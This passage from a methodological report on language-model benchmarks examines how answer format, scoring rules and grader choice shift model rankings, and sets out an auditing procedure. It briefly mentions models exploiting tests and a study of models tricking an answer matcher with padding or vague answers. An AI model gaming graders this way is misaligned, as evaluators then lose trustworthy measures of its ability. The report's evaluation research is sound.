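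Agreement between formats also varies with the test. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared model rankings on image questions asked with and without answer options. The Kendall correlation was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third. A correlation of 0.67 means that the two formats put about 84% of model pairs in the same order, while 0.09 means about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Showing each model its own written answer before it chose an option did not consistently restore the original rankings.

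### Models that lean towards "Yes"

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for traces of format in ordinary records of right and wrong answers. Their main data came from the second Open LLM Leaderboard and covered 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of a right answer = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance between model and item

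The distances come from a two-dimensional map on which every model and item has a position. A model does better on the items close to it than its overall level would predict. Items are close together when roughly the same models do unexpectedly well on them. The researchers fitted the map using only whether each model got each item right, without the answer key.

Luo and colleagues then checked what neighbouring items had in common, and found that items from the same task often sat near others with the same right answer. In Navigation, a task about following directions, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. They measured this on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all of an item's neighbours have the same answer. The score was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true or false, 0.70 for valid or invalid,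 and 0.37 for items answered by letter.

On Web of Lies, a logic task, the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores of 48.8% and 51.2% differ only because the answer key has slightly more "No" answers.

A tendency to say "Yes" is a shared factor because it affects every yes-or-no test, whatever the subject. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers in Navigation. If it answers "Yes" to the rest, it scores 76.8%, and if it answers "No", it scores 83.2%. The same habit would help or hurt on the next test, depending on the answer key. The gains and losses cancel out if the keys are balanced, as they do for a preference for the letter A, but they add up if most of a battery's keys lean towards "No".

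### Two models 14 answers apart

To estimate how much these tendencies contribute to a score, Luo and colleagues added answer-category terms to the equation, with a separate term for each model and each of the 41 possible right answers, such as "Yes", "False", "C" or "7". A positive term for "Yes" means that the model does better on items whose right answer is "Yes" than the rest of the equation predicts.

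In the main version, a model's "Yes" term is the same in every task. Adding these terms lowered the clustering of yes-or-no items from 0.96 to 0.37, so much of the pattern seems to come from a tendency that carries over from task to task. With a separate term for each combination of task and answer, the clustering fell further, to 0.11.

The researchers then ranked the models by their fitted scores, first with the answer terms and then without them, keeping every other estimate the same.

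| Model | Right answers out of 5,761 | Rank with answer terms | Rank without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Phi-3-mini | 3,253 | 396 | 814 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3,239 | 344 | 97 |
| QwQ-LCoT1-Merged | 3,148 | 438 | 441 |

Phi and DeepSeek differ by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Without the answer terms, they are 717 places apart in the ranking, while QwQ hardly moves. Across all 1,348 models, the median shift was 61 places, and 30 of the top 50 stayed in the top 50. With task-specific terms, the median shift was 22 places, and 43 of the top 50 stayed.

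These shifts don't measure how many places a model gains because of format, because they depend on where the researchers set zero. Each model's 41 terms add up to zero with every answer weighted equally, even though some answers are much more common than others. Seventeen of the answers are numbers that occur only in Object Counting, which has 250 items, or 4% of the total.

Leaving out the terms therefore works roughly like re-marking the test with equal weight for each answer, so that counting makes up 17/41, or 41%, of the result. This favours DeepSeek, which got 61% of the counting items right, while Phi got 39%. If every answer were equally common, each model's terms would average zero and no model would move.

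An answer term can also reflect content. "Yes" items and "No" items may require different reasoning, and a model that is better at one kind will have a higher term for that answer even if it has no preference for the word. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their terms can combine an answer's content with its label and position.

### Scoring the letter or the text

The clustering by right answer could also depend on how the evaluator scores the answers. Luo and colleagues tested this with 18 open models and 2,399 items from BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. They compared three conditions, and the prompt listed the options in all of them, unlike in cloze scoring. In the first, the options had no letters, and the scorer compared the probabilities of the option texts, such as "bottlenose dolphin" and "rainbow trout". In the second, the prompt added letters, but the scorer still compared the texts.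 The third used the same prompt as the second, but the scorer compared the letters.

Scoring the answer letters instead of the answer text, with the same prompt, made items with the same answer cluster more strongly. The increase was 0.09 with all 18 models and 0.06 without the smallest model, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. Printing the letters without scoring them did not increase the clustering, so the clustering depends partly on the scoring rule.

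Most choices still didn't follow the letters. When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the options in place, the models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time. Some of the 57% could come from a preference for a position, since the options didn't move.

Luo and colleagues corrected for letter preferences by adding a term for each letter, but this moved the ranking further from the one produced by text scoring without letters. If letter preferences had distorted the ranking, the correction should have brought the two closer. For 17 models, the rank correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88, and the average difference in rank grew from 0.6 to 1.8 places. With the eighteenth model included, the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

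The two rankings already agreed so closely that an adjustment could correct little. Leaving out the letter terms probably also removed some real ability. Letters after D can be right only in questions with more than four options, such as those in MMLU-Pro. A model that is good at those questions would receive higher terms for those letters, so leaving the terms out would discard part of that ability. Text scoring is also an imperfect standard, because the scorer didn't adjust for length and so tended to favour short options.

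The original correlation of 0.98 is evidence that letter preferences have little effect on the ranking, at least when models differ greatly in ability. The models tested ranged from 360 million to 32 billion parameters.

### Grouping tests by format

If format explained much of the difference between models, a model's results on some tests should help predict its results on others in the same format, even after accounting for its overall performance. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 open-weight models and text versions of 13 psychology experiments, such as remembering digits or judging what a character in a story believes.

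The study left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general level on the other 12 tasks. It then added the family's results on tasks in the same group to the prediction. Grouping the tasks by response format reduced the prediction error by 4.6%, but the 95% interval ran from −6.6% to 8.5%. Grouping them by the mental ability they were designed to test reduced the error by 3.0%, and that interval also included zero.

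This is only weak evidence against a format effect. The researchers chose the format groups after seeing their main results, and each group contains only a few tasks. When they simulated data in which the groups mattered about as much as they do in people, the interval excluded zero in only 26 of 100 simulations, so the test would often miss an effect of that size.

The same experiments did reveal a format habit in one task. After classifying a string of letters, a model had to bet one or two sweets on being right, and 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. In a second run, the researchers used letters to stand for the two bets and swapped their meanings. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whatever it stood for. Hou and colleagues found no reliable link between such response habits and the second main pattern in the scores across all 13 tasks. A strong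 format habit can therefore ruin one test without detectably affecting the rest of the battery.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, come closer to saying that format doesn't matter. They reduced the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks to eight underlying factors, and argue that tasks group by what they demand rather than by format. For example, two tests that both ask for a yes-or-no judgement about a pair of sentences fall under different factors, and a summarisation test shares a factor with a mathematics test.

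Another of their examples is weaker. They treat GPQA and TriviaQA as sharing a format because both ask questions, but GPQA is normally multiple-choice and TriviaQA requires a written answer. They also averaged results over three prompts for each task, which would have reduced the influence of any one template before the analysis began.

### Equal preparation for every test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give stronger evidence that one shared format skill does not dominate the differences between models. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and compared the models' rankings before and after fine-tuning.

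After equal training, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average Kendall correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ordered 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from 76%. The largest common component of the scores explained 86% of their variance, up from 70%.

If the models had differed mainly in a skill that all the tests shared, one would expect the opposite result. In the illustration, two tests in the same format correlate at 116/180, or 0.64. If training removed all differences in format skill and nothing else, the correlation would fall to 100/164, or 0.61. If it instead halved the part specific to each test, the correlation would rise to 116/148, or 0.78. Unequal preparation therefore seems to act more like noise specific to each test, which averaging over many tests reduces.

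The result shows that the specific differences were larger than the shared ones, but shared ones could still exist. If training removed all differences in format skill and also halved the specific part, the correlation would still rise, to 100/132, or 0.76. Smaller shared differences would also fit the earlier finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that newer models led by 7 to 12 points on three multiple-choice tests. An advantage of that size can affect many comparisons while explaining only a modest part of the differences among 61 very unequal models.

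The two mathematics benchmarks are close to a cell in Campbell and Fiske's table, since MathQA is multiple choice and GSM8K requires a written answer. The correlation between their rankings rose from 0.55 to 0.84 after the models received equal training. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from unequal preparation rather than a lasting difference between the formats. However, the problems also differ in content, and the training may have taught mathematics as well as the format.

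Some of the agreement after training could come from a shared method, since 22 of the 24 benchmarks compare the probabilities of ready-made answers. A ranking that uses no questions or answer options makes this less likely. Zhang and colleagues also ranked most of the models by how well they predicted new text from encyclopedia articles, online discussions and scientific papers. After equal training, these rankings agreed with the benchmark rankings at 0.74, almost as well as the benchmarks agreed with one another. Before training, the agreement was 0.48 with the benchmarks and 0.52 among the benchmarks themselves.

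If a shared test format caused much of the agreement between benchmarks, the benchmarks should agree with one another much more than with plain text prediction. This comparison is inexact because a ranking based on a large amount of text may contain less random error than one based on a single benchmark, which would raise the text-based ranking's correlation with other rankings.

Differences between models on safety tests also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. That figure is very uncertain because the study had only five models, and its design can't separate the effects of format from those of content.

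### Formats that suit some tasks

The illustration also assumes that a format affects every test in the same way, which isn't true in practice. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on eight tests, using both label scoring and cloze scoring. The table shows the models' average accuracy without solved examples.

| Test | Label scoring | Cloze scoring | Difference |
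|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

Label scoring suits exam questions, many of which make sense only with the options in view, such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" Cloze scoring suits tests that ask for the natural continuation of a text. In HellaSwag, for instance, a man puts bread in a toaster and the model chooses what happens next. Lee and colleagues suggest that this kind of task is closer to what models learned to do in pretraining. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps but often didn't close them.

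Switching all eight tests from cloze to label scoring would raise the average from 55.3% to 65.8%, although three of the scores would fall. On any given test, nearly all the models did better with the same format. Much of the change would therefore apply to every model and not affect their ranking. Rewording questions had a similar but smaller effect, lowering scores but leaving the rankings nearly the same.

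An unsuitable format can still change why models score differently on a particular test. On HellaSwag, the models averaged 70.8% with cloze scoring but only 34.4% with label scoring, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of them could evidently recognise a sensible ending but not report it by letter. The models that scored well with letters may have done so because they could handle the format, not because they understood the scenes best.

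## How can a battery be built and checked against a shared format?

A battery's builder can check for a shared format by asking the same questions in more than one format and comparing the results. The check has six steps:

1. List each test's response format, prompt template and scoring rule, along with its weight in the composite score.
2. Find the largest group of tests that share any one of these.
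3. Rewrite a sample of that group's items in at least one other format.
4. Check that the new versions keep the original meaning and have not become harder by accident.
5. Run every model on all the versions.
6. Report each format's results separately, with their uncertainty.

### Finding the largest shared group

The table lists the tests in an invented battery.

| Tests | Weight | Response format | Prompt template | Scoring rule |
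|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, law and history | 60% | Four options | Reason step by step, then box the answer | A program reads the box |
| Mathematics | 20% | Short final answer | Reason step by step, then box the answer | A program reads the box |
| Essay writing | 20% | Free text | A different prompt for each essay | A model judge |

Multiple-choice tests make up 60% of the weight, and tests that require a boxed answer make up 80%. The effective number of formats is 2.3 when counted by response format and 1.5 when counted by scoring rule. A builder who checked only response formats would miss the larger group, in which a model that omits the box loses marks in four subjects.

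A builder who is still choosing tests can also follow Campbell and Fiske's design and test each subject in at least two formats.

### Rewriting the items

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* used a simple text search to remove such questions from MMLU-Pro, which left 7,130 of the original 12,032.

Stricter checks remove far more questions. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* started with 80,694 questions, of which 30,669 passed the first screening and 11,842 (15%) reached the final set. One language model wrote each new version, two others reviewed it, and a fourth decided when the reviewers disagreed. The researchers dropped a question if any of its 12 versions still failed after three attempts. Human reviewers judged that only 91% of the rewrites they checked were self-contained.

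Removing the options usually makes a question harder, which is the effect the audit measures, but rewording the question can also make it harder by accident. To check the wording, researchers can put the original options back under the rewritten question and see whether models do as well as they did on the original. This check won't reveal whether the question is too vague without its options. For example, it may be unclear whether "an owl" is enough or the answer has to be "a barn owl". Subject experts need to check for that.

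### A worked audit

Suppose researchers give two invented models 2,000 matched items, once as multiple choice with four options and once as free text.

| | Multiple choice | Free text | Free text plus blind guessing | Excess from seeing the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 66% | 74.5% | 9.5 points |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 77.5% | 2.5 points |

The last two columns come from the exploitation formula, which accounts for blind guessing. Model A leads by 4 points with the options and trails by 4 points without them. Both models average 75% over the two formats, so a composite score would show a tie and hide the reversal.

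To see whether chance could explain the two gaps, the researchers can calculate the standard error of the difference between the models' scores:

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n]

Here a and b are the two scores and n is the number of items. The standard error is 1.2 points for A's lead on multiple choice and 1.5 for B's lead on free text. The 95% confidence intervals, about two standard errors either way, run from 1.6 to 6.4 points for A's lead and from 1.1 to 6.9 for B's, so neither includes zero. With only 500 items, the interval for B's lead would run from −1.8 to 9.8, so the reversal would be uncertain.

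The difference in excess is 7 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 10.2 if we treat the four scores as independent. Because the models answered the same questions, a paired comparison usually gives narrower intervals. For example, if A alone was right on 200 multiple-choice items and B alone on 120, the standard error of A's 4-point lead falls to 0.9 points.

Faulty rewrites are a separate source of error, and adding more items won't reduce it. If 5% of the free-text versions were unanswerable, A would score 69.5% on the answerable ones and B would score 73.7%. The excess would then be 6.9 points for A and slightly below zero for B. Faulty rewrites could therefore explain all of B's excess but less than a third of A's, and they wouldn't explain the reversal, because they affect both models.

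### Marking free text by answer matching

An audit of this size needs a cheap way to mark thousands of free-text answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which the model answers the question without seeing any options. A second model, the matcher, then reads the question, the reply and the correct answer, and decides whether the reply matches. It accepts a more specific reply, such as "Labrador" when the correct answer is "dog", and numbers within 1% of the correct value. An ordinary model judge isn't given the correct answer, so it has to work out for itself whether the reply is right.

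The researchers first compared several methods on the hardest MATH problems, where a program can check free-text answers reliably. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| How the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Free text, DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
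| Free text, Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| Free text, DeepSeek V3 as judge without the key | 0.72 |
| A separate true-or-false verdict on every option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The model scored about 50% with the true-or-false method, close to its 52% with answer matching, but the questions it got right often differed between the two methods. An average score can therefore be accurate even when many results on individual questions are wrong.

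Lucky guesses can't fully explain the low figure for multiple choice. If the model had solved the same 52% of problems again and guessed blindly on the rest, π would have been about 0.75. The comparison also favours answer matching, because the matcher and the program mark the same reply, while multiple choice requires a new attempt. A model can solve a problem once and fail the next time even when the format stays the same.

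Two of the researchers marked ordinary-language replies from four models, about 800 each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Marking took about a minute for an MMLU-Pro reply and about five minutes for a GPQA question with four replies. They based their results on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA questions that both thought were specific enough and had only one correct answer.

The best matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 4B came close. Judges without the answer key did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest ones' errors were wrong answers they accepted. The humans also marked by comparing replies with the key, so the agreement shows that models can do this matching but doesn't show that the keys are right.

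Answer matching changed the rankings of 17 models. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers tune the last three models for chat, where people rarely offer a list of options. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached about 60%.

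The method cost no more to run than multiple choice, and with some matchers it cost less. Models wrote longer replies when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then went through the options if none matched their result. Running the matcher added little to the cost. These costs exclude the human work of choosing suitable questions, which removed more than half of the original items. Law, psychology and history lost many of their questions, so such an audit provides the least evidence about subjects whose questions rely heavily on their options.

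Answer matching also doesn't suit questions with many correct answers, or tasks such as translation and summarising. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether models could trick the matcher. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that padding, vague answers and contradictions generally lowered scores. However, one small matcher gave far higher scores than the others, so results depend on which matcher is used.

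### One grader for every test

If the same model grades every test in a battery, its mistakes become another shared influence on the scores. Using several models as graders helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would give as much information is:

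effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with r = 0.39, the formula gives 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise the result above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

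More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three-model panel's, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so making a panel more independent does not always make it more accurate.

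*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, which are built only to choose from a list. Switching to a different type of automated grader may therefore not solve the problem.

The judges in the first two of these experiments had no answer key. Matchers with a key make fewer errors, so they have fewer to share. Chandak and colleagues also found no significant changes in ranking when they switched between three matchers. The human marking matters because all three could still share an error.

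A grader that is more lenient with one model can also change the ranking. In the worked audit, accepting 12% of model B's wrong answers and none of model A's could account for all of B's 4-point lead in free text. About 6% of B's accepted answers would then be wrong, so people re-marking 200 accepted answers from each model would expect to find about 11 mistakes for B and none for A.

If three judges mark each reply, 2,000 items still provide 2,000 observations, not 6,000. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, a difference was statistically significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each item once.

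### Finding flawed multiple-choice items

Some tests will have to stay multiple choice, and a builder can at least look for badly written items. *BenchMarker* uses language models to make three checks:

- **Contamination:** The tool searches the web for the question and answer, and a model judges whether the item appears there almost word for word.
- **Shortcuts:** Three models see only the options, pick an answer and guess the question. The tool flags an item if they find the right answer without guessing what the question asked.
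- **Writing errors:** Models check each item against 19 rules from education research, such as having one right answer and making the wrong ones plausible.

The researchers checked the tool against 8,042 human labels. The best models agreed with people on 71% of the contamination labels, 82% of the shortcut labels and 82% of the writing labels for AI benchmarks. The contamination check mostly missed items that people could find online, so its counts are probably too low.

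The researchers then checked up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. They found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online and flagged shortcuts in more than a fifth of the items from Social IQa, a test of social common sense. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two writing rules. Exam questions written by educators had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or models, but more of them were online, often on study sites.

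Counting the items that models answered correctly without seeing the question greatly overstated the number of shallow shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, the share of suspect items fell from 83% to 6% after the researchers excluded those where the models had guessed the question. But much of that test is online, so the models may have made some of those guesses from memory.

Removing the items flagged for shortcuts left ten models in the same order and barely changed their scores. This is evidence that shallow cues have little effect on the ranking of these models, but elimination and working backwards could still affect it, since both are possible even with well-written items.

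Removing items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random also moved Gemini to second and Claude to third, so writing errors explain only part of the change in ranking.

Repairs can introduce new faults. To make MMLU harder, MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model. By *BenchMarker*'s count, the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the right answer for how much an element's atomic number changes is "zero", but "does not change" is also an option. When GPT-5.2 was asked to fix TruthfulQA's writing errors, 56% of the items gained a new error. A builder therefore has to repeat the checks after each repair, and the writing check alone takes 19 model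 calls per item.

### What other remedies cost

| Remedy | What it reduces | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the options appear | Trying each option in the problem | Guessing and elimination at the last step | Two steps per item, and most reasoning models start reasoning again |
| Several prompts per item | Luck with one template | Help from the options | Every extra prompt is another full run |
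| A format kept secret until testing | Practice with that exact format | A general skill at handling new formats | New versions for each round, which outsiders can't check in advance |
| Code or agent tasks with checkable results | Guessing and help from options | Skill with the tools and the submission rules | Long runs and a test environment for every task |

If a model reasons before it sees the options, a builder can keep an existing test and its automatic marking. For reasoning models that can't switch off their reasoning, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* also tried replacing the right answer with "No other option is correct" in some items when the options appeared at the second step. Most models' scores fell, by 2 to 15 points. The whole study covered 27 models and several formats. It cost $2,146.51 in OpenAI fees and used the equivalent of almost five years on one graphics processor.

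Using several prompts per question quickly multiplies the number of items to run. The multi-format experiment put each of its 11,842 questions in four formats with three wordings each, which made 142,104 items. A smaller audit could try several prompts on only a sample of questions, to find out how much the template affects results before running more.

Keeping a format secret works best when the format is new, since developers can practise it once the results are out. Secrecy can also unfairly lower the score of a model that can handle the material but misinterprets the instructions. A few solved examples in the prompt would reduce that risk without revealing the format in advance.

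In a coding task, running the model's program against tests makes a correct result hard to guess. But this works only where a program can check the result, and benchmarks from different fields can still share shell commands and rules for submitting files, as some do in the current Intelligence Index.

### Keeping the planned mix

Quality checks can also undo a builder's planned mix of formats. For *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write 16,669 test questions in several formats, then removed those that were faulty or impossible to score.

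| Format | Written | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one right answer | 10,324 | 9,708 | 6% |
| Open-ended | 3,366 | 2,869 | 15% |
| Multiple choice, several right answers | 1,397 | 1,121 | 20% |
| Structured answer, such as a table | 1,439 | 1,094 | 24% |

Single-answer multiple choice grew from 62% to 65% of the questions because questions in other formats failed more often. A builder who wants a fixed mix has to write extra questions in those formats or adjust the weights afterwards.

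The mix may also affect how well a battery separates strong models from weak ones. Zheng and colleagues measured this as discrimination, the correlation between success on an item and success on the rest of the test. Average discrimination ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, depending on which model wrote the questions. Models that wrote more faulty questions tended to produce less discriminating tests (correlation −0.62).

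Zheng and colleagues report that discrimination varied with format, but they give no figure for each format. They also left out answers marked by a model judge, which removed most open-ended questions from this comparison. The result is a good reason to publish the format mix and the share of answers that a model judged, as they recommend, but it doesn't show that one format separates models better than another. As with the reliability statistics, a dominant format can raise discrimination without making the battery a better measure of ability.

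### Ranking models or estimating ability in use

Multiple choice may be good enough for ranking models if an audit finds the same order on matched free-text items. Using several prompts and the same settings for every model also helps, because it makes one model less likely to rank higher by luck. If the order reverses in free text, as it does for models A and B, the builder should publish both rankings instead of averaging them into a tie.

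Estimating how well a model will perform in use requires accurate scores as well as a correct ranking of models. Answer matching suits factual questions with one correct answer, and agent tasks suit longer work with a result that a program can check. If users will ask questions without offering options, the free-text scores of 66% and 70% are better estimates than the multiple-choice scores of 84% and 80%. They still only estimate performance on questions like those in the test, so the builder also needs to draw items from the kind of work people will give the model.
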